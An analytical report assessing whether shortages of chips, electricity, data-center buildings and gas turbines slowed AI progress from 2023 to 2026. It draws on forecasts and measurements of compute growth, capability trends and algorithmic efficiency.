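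It is harder to say whether the shortage slowed AI progress. Test scores began rising faster in April 2024, in the middle of the packaging shortage, but a lack of compute for experiments probably kept GPT-5 smaller than OpenAI would have liked. The verdict for 2023 to 2025 is "partly held" because chips were scarce and some developers had less compute than they wanted, but progress as a whole did not slow.

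In October 2026, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counted 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction and said that the shortage "could move to chips", which implies that buildings and electricity had recently been the tighter limit. If the shortage does move, chip factories will be the main limit again once those data centers open.

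## Did electricity and data-center construction hold AI back?

AI chips need a building with power and cooling. In 2025 and 2026, such buildings became harder to find than chips for at least some companies. Developers responded by generating their own electricity, and the largest AI sites kept growing.

### What the forecasters expected

In 2024, Epoch AI thought that by 2030 developers could build single campuses (groups of data-center buildings on one site) drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts. Even 1 gigawatt is about what the most power-hungry industrial plants, such as aluminium smelters, use. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility company, had said that sites for 1 gigawatt existed but one for 5 would be hard to find. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a campus of up to 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought one local grid was unlikely to support more than 10 gigawatts of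 AI training, because all the data centers in Northern Virginia would need about that much by 2030.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity in 2025. When choosing sites, developers were putting "speed-to-power", the time a site must wait for electricity, ahead of the price of power or land. In Northern Virginia, the wait could be as long as seven years. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, also saw new power capacity as the main technological barrier to building 5-gigawatt clusters within five years.

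Edelman and Ho wrote the 2025 Epoch AI essay that predicted slower compute growth because of longer lead times. They based their rule, an extra year for each tenfold increase in compute, on these estimates:

| What the company must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
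| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho started from OpenAI's compute, worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. A trillion-dollar cluster would be 67 times larger, or about 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would delay it by about two years. They arrived at five years because they assumed that investors would wait to see what each step's products earned before paying for the next, so a longer build would postpone every later one. If companies start the next project before the last one has opened, much of the predicted delay disappears.

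### How much power the forecast run needs

Epoch AI's forecast training run for 2030, at 2e29 FLOP, is 5,000 times the size of Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI did not expect the power to rise 5,000-fold, for these reasons:

| Change by 2030 | Effect on power needed |
| --- | --- |
| Training run 5,000 times larger | × 5,000 |
| Chips do more operations per watt, improving 28% a year | ÷ 4 |
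| Chips use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | ÷ 2 |
| The run lasts three times as long | ÷ 3 |

The three savings multiply to 24, and 5,000 divided by 24 is about 208. Multiplying 208 by 27 megawatts gives 5.6 gigawatts, which Epoch AI rounded to 6.

The efficiency assumption now looks low. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more efficient each year. Over six years, that is a 7.5-fold improvement instead of 4-fold, which would reduce the run's power needs to about 3 gigawatts. However, if the 40% already includes the move to 8-bit numbers, that move should not be counted again, and the estimate returns to 6 gigawatts. The length of the run matters just as much. If runs still typically lasted 72 days, as Meta's did, the original calculation would give about 17 gigawatts.

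Six gigawatts is about half a percent of U.S. generating capacity. The power exists, but new customers can't get it quickly.

### Why the grid is slow

American power stations can generate more than 1,200 gigawatts, but in 2023 they produced an average of 477. Much of the unused capacity is available only at certain times. A grid has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon and the coldest night, when little capacity is idle and some plants produce less than usual. Planners therefore count only the share of each plant's rated capacity that they expect to have at those times. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts 95% for nuclear plants, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. By these figures, replacing a 1-gigawatt coal plant with solar alone would take about 6.5 gigawatts of panels.

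CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that although rated capacity had grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, effective capacity had stayed flat and may have fallen. This caused little trouble while national demand was also flat, as it had been since about 2007. CSIS says the country now has practically no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a matching gigawatt of effective capacity in the same region. New plants must also replace old ones that close, and utilities give those replacements priority over data centers.

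A new power plant then has to connect to the grid. The grid operator studies whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra power and which upgrades the owner must pay for. Many applicants drop out, which can force the operator to redo the studies for those behind them in the queue. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that plants completed in 2023 took a median of 55 months to go from requesting a connection to operating. Large customers such as data centers go through their own studies. Texas moves faster because it connects plants before all the upgrades are built and cuts their output when lines become congested.

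Equipment is slow to arrive too. A large site needs transformers to step high-voltage power down to a level it can use. In mid-2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks.

### Gas turbines

Gas is the usual choice for new capacity because it runs in any weather and, according to CSIS, construction can take as little as a year. The wait for turbines is much longer. By January 2026, GE Vernova, one of three large turbine makers, had sold out through 2028 despite several production increases, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). By July, it was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

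GE Vernova's (2026) figures explain the date. Its orders and reservations grew from 100 to 116 gigawatts in the second quarter. It expected to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter. At that rate, 116 gigawatts would take almost six years to build. It plans to raise annual output to 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. Jaffe (2026) reports backlogs of 69 gigawatts at Siemens Energy and 35 at Mitsubishi, the other two large turbine makers. The three companies' backlogs total about 220 gigawatts, as much gas capacity as the United States added between 2001 and 2005.

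Turbine prices also point to a real shortage. The Russian technology site ServerNews reported in November that GE Vernova expected its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025 (*Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, 2026). Data-center operators made up only about 20% of its roughly 100 gas customers, so AI companies are competing for turbines with utilities around the world.

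GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, doubts that turbine supply is the main cause of delay for most projects. According to Industrial Info Resources, he said that over a three-year project, construction, permits and fuel supply were often the real constraint, and that many customers had chosen 2030 delivery over 2029 because the rest of their project would not be ready. Strazik sells turbines, so he has reason to play down the wait for them. But if customers are passing up earlier slots, faster turbine production alone would not get them power much sooner.

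### Colossus

xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, is the clearest case of a company avoiding the wait for the grid. xAI, now part of SpaceX, took over a disused appliance factory and had 100,000 H100s running there by September 2024. It did the work in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes about two years, according to Edelman and Ho. At 1,700 watts per chip, the cluster needed about 170 megawatts, far more than the local utility could supply that summer. xAI rented gas generators that arrive by road, and later added Tesla batteries to smooth out swings in demand.

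The 122 days did not include putting up a building, so they are a poor guide to projects that start on empty land. But xAI also moved quickly at its next site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI lists no working compute there in February 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 and 560,000 in April 2026.

Portable generators cost far more to run than a large power plant, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI (2025) estimates that a gigawatt data center costs about $29 billion, including its chips, or $5.8 billion a year over five years. At full power, it would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At illustrative prices of $60 per megawatt-hour for grid power and $150 for on-site power, the yearly bills would be about $530 million and $1.3 billion. The difference is about 14% of the $5.8 billion yearly cost of the site. If the finished site stood idle for a year waiting for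 the grid, the owner would waste the full $5.8 billion. A developer who can finish the building early therefore has good reason to pay more than double for electricity.

Residents near Colossus, who already had poor air quality, also objected to pollution from the generators. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 gas turbines at the site. xAI had applied for permits for 15 and treated the machines as temporary. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025, but the dispute continued as xAI expanded into Mississippi. By November 2026, ServerNews was reporting a possible $6.1 million fine over a data center there and new litigation about gas turbines.

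### Other ways to get power

Many developers have followed xAI and built power generation at their own sites, known as behind-the-meter power. According to CSIS, Meta's planned 2-gigawatt data center in Louisiana will have two large gas plants beside it and 1.5 gigawatts of solar power elsewhere. ExxonMobil planned 1.5 gigawatts of gas generation for data centers with no grid connection. These plants still need turbines, so developers have also looked beyond the big manufacturers. ProEnergy, an American company, rebuilds old Boeing 747 engines as 48-megawatt generators and had sold 21 of them for two data-center projects by October 2025. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in American gas-turbine orders, according to ServerNews.

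Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, and developers who use them don't have to wait for turbines. In 2025, Bloom Energy, the best-known American supplier, promised to power a whole Oracle data center within 90 days. Fuel cells generally cost more per kilowatt than a large gas plant, but the Colossus calculation suggests that many developers can afford the difference.

Batteries can power a site through the few hours when the grid is short of electricity, and developers can also reduce their own demand during those hours. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that existing American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new large customers if those customers gave up an average of 0.25% of their possible yearly electricity use, equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown. Training runs could easily tolerate this, but it would be harder for services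 that answer users' questions. The study did not model whether local power lines could carry the extra load, so the usable amount is probably smaller. Google signed agreements with two utilities in 2025 to cut AI work at times of peak demand.

Utilities are also keeping old coal plants open. CSIS argues that this frees new plants to serve data centers, but 70% of American coal capacity is at least 40 years old, and the plants will have to close eventually. According to figures CSIS collected, restarting closed nuclear plants and upgrading working ones could add about 5 gigawatts. CSIS did not expect new kinds of reactors to contribute much before the mid-2030s.

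### Training across several sites

A developer can also divide a training run among data centers on different grids. Each site processes part of every batch, and the sites exchange their results before updating the model. Google probably trained Gemini Ultra this way, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so that they can work as a single system.

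Epoch AI estimated how much power a single AI training run could use in 2030. It started from about 40 gigawatts of American data-center capacity in 2024, which would reach about 90 gigawatts in 2030 at 15% annual growth. Ordinary internet services would need about 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company held a third of the AI share and devoted 80% of it to training, one run could use about 8 gigawatts. Because each step is uncertain, the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 gigawatts.

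Moving data between sites is unlikely to prevent this. A model trained with 2e29 FLOP at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would have about 41 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, one set of updates is 6.5e14 bits. A connection carrying 4 petabits (4e15 bits) a second, the low end of what Epoch AI expected, would move it in about 0.16 seconds. At 60 million tokens per batch, the run has about 14 million batches. Sending every update once would take 26 days, and sending results back as well would bring the total to 52. That would slow training, but it fits within a nine-month run, and developers can overlap some of the communication with computing.

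Epoch AI's supply estimate was probably low. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, later counted more than 80 gigawatts of American data-center projects that could open by 2030, compared with the 50 gigawatts of growth in Epoch AI's calculation. Not all of those projects will open, and CSIS considered power supply the biggest risk to them.

### How fast the largest sites have grown

Epoch AI follows construction with satellite images, permits and company disclosures, a method it set out in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. These are some of the sites that have held the record for computing power, with the largest site planned for early 2028:

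| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle (for Anthropic) | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 3.7 million |

Epoch AI found that the record has doubled every seven months. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for Colossus 2.

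The record for a single site's electrical power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, more slowly than the record for computing power. Computing power per site is growing about 3.3-fold a year and electricity use about 2.3-fold. The ratio of 1.43 is close to the 40% yearly improvement in hardware efficiency. A forecast may therefore look right in one unit and wrong in another. At these rates, a tenfold increase takes about 23 months for a site's computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, and about 33 months for its watts. OpenAI's spending on compute, growing 2.2-fold a year, would take about 35 months to increase tenfold.

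Growth did not slow when power became scarce. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered earlier years, found that the computing power of leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled annually. In the later records, both computing power and electricity needs grew faster. The comparison is rough because the earlier data cover individual supercomputers and the later data cover whole sites.

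The plans do point to a slowdown. The seven-month trend would give a site of about 5.2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, compared with 3.7 million planned at Hyperion. But the gap may only reflect projects missing from Epoch AI's list, since a site that takes 18 months to build might not have broken ground when Epoch AI compiled the list in June 2026.

Epoch AI found in November 2025 that gigawatt sites could be built in two years or less. This was partly a forecast, because no site had yet reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI measured from the first visible land clearing to the earliest date on which a site's total power was expected to pass a gigawatt. It estimated power partly from rooftop cooling equipment, a method that can be off by a factor of two. The study covered only some of the largest American projects, whose owners were in the greatest hurry.

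Epoch AI expected the first gigawatt sites from early 2026, and they seem to have arrived a little late. If a site needed 1,700 watts per H100 in 2024 and efficiency has improved by 40% a year since, the record site of May 2026 used about 0.7 gigawatts and Colossus 2 now uses about 1.2. This crude estimate suggests that the first site passed a gigawatt around the middle of the year. Even so, Colossus 2 would have taken well under two years to reach that size.

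### Idle chips, cancelled projects and local opposition

The records come from the most successful companies, and others had more trouble. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that the company was short of "warm shells", buildings ready to receive power and equipment, rather than chips. He had chips in inventory that he could not plug in. CSIS had written the same of the largest cloud companies in general. This is strong evidence that power and buildings were holding back at least one major company. It also helps explain how chips could be scarce worldwide while some sat unused, since Microsoft's rivals could not use the chips in its inventory.

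Cancellations are harder to interpret, because a cancelled contract can mean that one company changed its plans while another took the site. In February 2025, analysts at TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a few hundred megawatts of data centers, and many investors took this as a sign of weak demand. Nine months later, Nadella said Microsoft was short of buildings. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, but Epoch AI lists an expansion there under Microsoft, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents planned for late 2027.

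Local opposition has stopped some data-center projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large project, and St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers. In early 2026, legislators in New York and several other states introduced bills to pause new data centers statewide.

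These decisions have so far affected where developers build more than how much they build. CSIS found investment moving to states with easier permits and faster power, and 29 states were on course to more than double their data-center capacity. Developers will have fewer places to move if more states adopt moratoria. A company can avoid a seven-year grid queue by buying generators, but generators won't get it around a ban.

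### How the predictions have done

| Prediction | Record by December 2026 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2024: campuses of 1–5 gigawatts by 2030 | Largest site probably a little over 1 gigawatt | Low end probably reached; high end not yet tested |
| Epoch AI, 2024: power is the first limit on a 2e29 FLOP run by 2030 | Largest runs around 1e27 FLOP | Not yet tested |
| CSIS: electricity is the tightest limit on American compute | True for some large companies in 2025, but record sites kept growing | Partly held |
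| Edelman and Ho, 2025: longer lead times will soon slow compute growth | No clear slowdown; gigawatt sites took about two years or less | Not yet tested; early evidence against |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025: on trend, 9 gigawatts for the leading system of 2030 | Ahead of that path | Not yet tested |

CSIS was right that electricity had become scarce, and the shortage left some chips idle. But its example of xAI's generators shows why the shortage did not stop the fastest builders. They could use gas generators instead of the grid, at a cost that was small compared with that of the chips. The shortage determined which companies could expand and where, and it probably reduced total expansion somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much.

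Edelman and Ho have so far overestimated the delays. They estimated that a $10–30 billion project would take two to three years, but Epoch AI's later measurements suggest two years or less at about $29 billion. They expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to be running 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Companies have also started several enormous sites at once instead of waiting for the first to prove profitable, which removes the main reason for delays to accumulate. Edelman and Ho did write that the effect could be half as large as they estimated, and that developers could shorten projects by applying for permits before they had funding.

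The physical-bottleneck argument could still prove right at a larger scale. A company's $300 billion cluster would need new chip factories, and nobody has built a leading-edge one in as little as two years. Turbine output will rise by only half between 2026 and 2030, while the power use of the largest AI site has been doubling every ten months. If that rate continued, the largest site would pass 5 gigawatts around the end of 2028, and portable generators and old jet engines would supply a much smaller share of its power.

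## Has the compute shortage of 2026 slowed AI progress?

In 2026, the shortages of memory, buildings and power left anyone who wanted to run AI models short of compute. Anthropic cut its customers' usage quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, which needed far more compute per request than a chatbot. By May the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI, although rents usually fall as newer chips arrive. Anthropic also agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for the whole of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on compute in 2025.

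Record spending didn't prevent the shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) noted in April that part of the year's nearly $700 billion in capital spending was going to leases and power contracts that would provide compute only later.

### Demand against serving capacity

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce for users and compared that with how many tokens people wanted. A model first processes the whole request at once, which takes mostly arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters and stored data about the earlier text, so memory speed tends to limit this stage. Long requests, such as those from agents working through a large software project, take a lot of chip time in both stages.

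Epoch AI calculated how fast Nvidia's two newest systems could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These systems made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. After adjusting the theoretical speeds to fit 111 measured runs, Epoch AI found that these systems together could write about 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens and 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens.

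Providers worldwide were processing about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both requests and answers. The chips could have handled that load for short and medium requests, so the forecast of a crunch depended on growth. The number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to serve them about 3.4-fold. At unchanged prices, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple each year. Epoch AI also calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the Nvidia systems could supply for the longest requests.

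The tenfold figure probably overstates the growth in computing work, because providers now answer many requests with smaller, cheaper models. Nobody outside the companies knows the mix of models they use. The higher rents and tighter quotas are better evidence of scarcity than the calculation.

By autumn, supply had grown faster than Epoch AI had projected. In November, Li measured agent capacity growing 4.6-fold a year. If demand were still growing tenfold, it would outgrow capacity by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9. Anthropic had also bought more compute. Its reported spending on compute rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. But the shortage had not ended. In mid-November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply.

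### Users, experiments and the best models

A compute shortage could mean that companies serve fewer users, researchers have less compute for experiments and training, or the best models improve more slowly. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for all of them.

Only the shortage's effect on users is well documented, and it was narrow. Companies limited heavy users and dropped an expensive product, but the total number of users kept rising. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August.

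There is less evidence on research compute. OpenAI gave half of its compute to research and development in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024, so serving users did take chips that researchers might have had. But OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5-fold that year. Even if the research share fell from 75% (a guess) to 50%, researchers would have ended the year with about three times as much compute as they had at the start. No leading developer has published its split for 2026. Researchers may well have had less compute than they wanted, as OpenAI's did when it built GPT-5, but there is no sign that they had less than before.

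### What the capability measures show

The most-watched measure of the best models is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert, then gives the same tasks to a model. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating a task's length to the model's chance of completing it. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model doesn't necessarily work for that long itself.

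*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025, the best horizon would have grown to only about seven hours.

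The length of the time horizon is much less certain than how fast it is growing. Very long tasks are expensive to test on people, so METR has few of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 collection take eight hours or more, and that is double the earlier number (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would be about eleven days on 3.6 months. But if the human times were consistently off by as much as individual testers differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time itself could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the reanalysis could not test.

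Equal steps on METR's scale can also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models had passed 30 minutes before the shortage, so this can't explain their growth in 2026. If anything, it makes their earlier growth look too fast by comparison.

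The more serious limit is that the gains depend on the kind of task. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on them. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

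Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have published on how long a task their models can handle in the companies' own work. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates implied. These findings are a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary office work. The slower growth is weak evidence that the shortage slowed AI progress, because the data cover four months and there is no comparable series from before the shortage.

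Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also shows no slowdown. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November, five points above the previous best. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but that it was a single score. GPT-5 scored about 152 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 about 160 in April 2026. The top score therefore rose about 8 points in eight months, then about 14 points in the seven months when compute was shortest. Three models are a crude basis for a trend, and a point may not represent the same amount of progress at different levels, but a severe slowdown would probably still show in these scores.

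Evidence from Anthropic is especially relevant because it was the company limiting its customers' usage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, as measured by an internal version of Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the finding.

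The physical-bottleneck argument partly held in the 2026 shortage. Compute was scarce and some users got less of it, but the best models kept improving at least as fast as before on everything researchers can measure well. They might have improved even faster with more chips.

### How leading developers outgrew the world's supply

The leading developers escaped the worst of the shortage partly because they were taking a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 390,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That outpaced the world's stock, which tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives these central estimates for the five largest developers at the end of 2025:

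| Developer | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million |
| Total | 6.1 million |

The estimates for Google and Meta are rough because both companies also use AI chips for other purposes. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

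Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by then were working, so the five developers had between 38% and 51% of the working total. Companies used much of the rest to choose posts and advertisements for social media users, serve cloud customers or run other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic could bid for that compute because their revenue was growing so fast.

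### When the share runs out

No company can hold more than all of the world's compute, so growth of this kind has to end. Epoch AI illustrated how soon with a simple case. Two developers start with 20% of the world's compute. Theirs grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, so their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Starting with a world total of 100 units gives:

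| Year | World's compute | The two developers' compute | Their share | Growth in everyone else's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

The two could not keep this up for a sixth year, because they would need 81,920 units and the world would have only 72,900. Trouble would start earlier, because by the fifth year everyone else's compute would hardly be growing, and other companies would bid up prices before accepting that.

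The timing depends heavily on how fast the world's supply grows. If the stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of quarterly chip sales, the two developers would reach 80% in about three years instead of five. At the same growth rates, the top five developers together would go from 38% to about 90% in three years.

Once the leading developers' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, the total would have to grow fourfold too. Chips give about 30% more compute per dollar each year, so spending on them would have to triple annually. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $9 trillion in 2029, more than a quarter of the US economy. Without the economic transformation that Epoch AI mentioned, the leading developers' compute growth will therefore slow before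 the end of the decade.

Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at that point, and simple arithmetic supports this view. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled to 100 units, so that 67 of them are new, and annual spending then stays flat. If chips improve 30% a year, the world adds 87 units the next year, then 113, then 147, and the stock more than quadruples in three years. Companies can also train better models with the compute they already have.

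The strongest objection is that better methods may depend on growing compute. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some improvements may appear only in larger training runs than anyone has tried. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises this possibility of "scale-dependent algorithms" and warns that progress in methods might be much slower without larger runs. Slower compute growth would then limit the size of models and also delay the discoveries that were supposed to make up for it.

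The record of 2026 can't settle this. Davidson cites METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks at Anthropic as evidence against the objection, but Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at the time. Nobody has yet seen how a leading developer fares when its compute grows slowly. If spending kept rising 70% a year, as it has recently, and chips kept improving 30% a year, the world's compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year. A tenfold increase would take almost three years, versus about 20 months at the fourfold rate. If progress in methods does depend on scale, it would slow too, but the stock of chips would still be growing.

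## How far can better methods make up for missing chips?

If the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing, developers could still improve their models by using the chips better. Their gains would depend on algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. Better model designs, training procedures and training data all raise it.

### Measuring better methods

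Researchers can measure how much less compute a later model needed to reach the same performance, or how much better it performed with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both approaches.

For years, the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two tests of text prediction and found that the compute needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls 2.8-fold each year. Growth in compute still contributed more than better methods to the improvement over the period.

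Most later estimates are higher. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked backwards from METR's time horizons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the smallest training run to reach each score on an index of tests. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the 2024 study, compared the evidence and made a new guess.

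| Source | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16-fold (median) | 60-fold with a different weighting |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because there is little data. Leading developers seldom disclose their training compute, and tests go out of date as models reach top scores, so some estimates use only a handful of models. Comparing so few models can give misleading results. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that difference were treated as a trend, it would imply a fivefold saving every month, or 244 million-fold a year.

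Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. One of Ho's earlier models assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Most estimates also miss much of the gain from post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute post-training takes.

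*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three sources that all give a rate of about three or four times a year: the 2024 study; a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and *The Price of Progress* (2025). It argues that the three figures describe quite different things, so their agreement doesn't confirm them. For instance, *The Price of Progress* divides the fall in the price of running open models by the fall in hardware prices, so its figure covers the compute needed to use a model, while the 2024 study covers the compute needed to train one.

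Comparing two models directly gives a similar rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of two to five each year. There is therefore good evidence for several-fold yearly progress, but not for any single figure.

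### What would remain if chips stopped growing

Suppose that each year training compute triples and better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, then grows ninefold a year, or 729-fold in three years. If training compute stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow threefold a year, or 27-fold in three years.

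The loss is smaller than it looks from those totals, because ability tends to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute, as it did on GPQA. If that pattern holds, progress would continue at half its former speed. It would keep about two thirds of that speed if methods improve tenfold a year, and about two fifths if they improve only twofold.

This calculation assumes the two rates are independent, and they may not be. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that if compute growth halved, growth in time horizons would halve too. In the example above, halving compute growth alone would cut the speed by only a quarter, so their forecast implies that progress in methods would slow too. One possible reason is Davidson's point that some methods may help only in large training runs.

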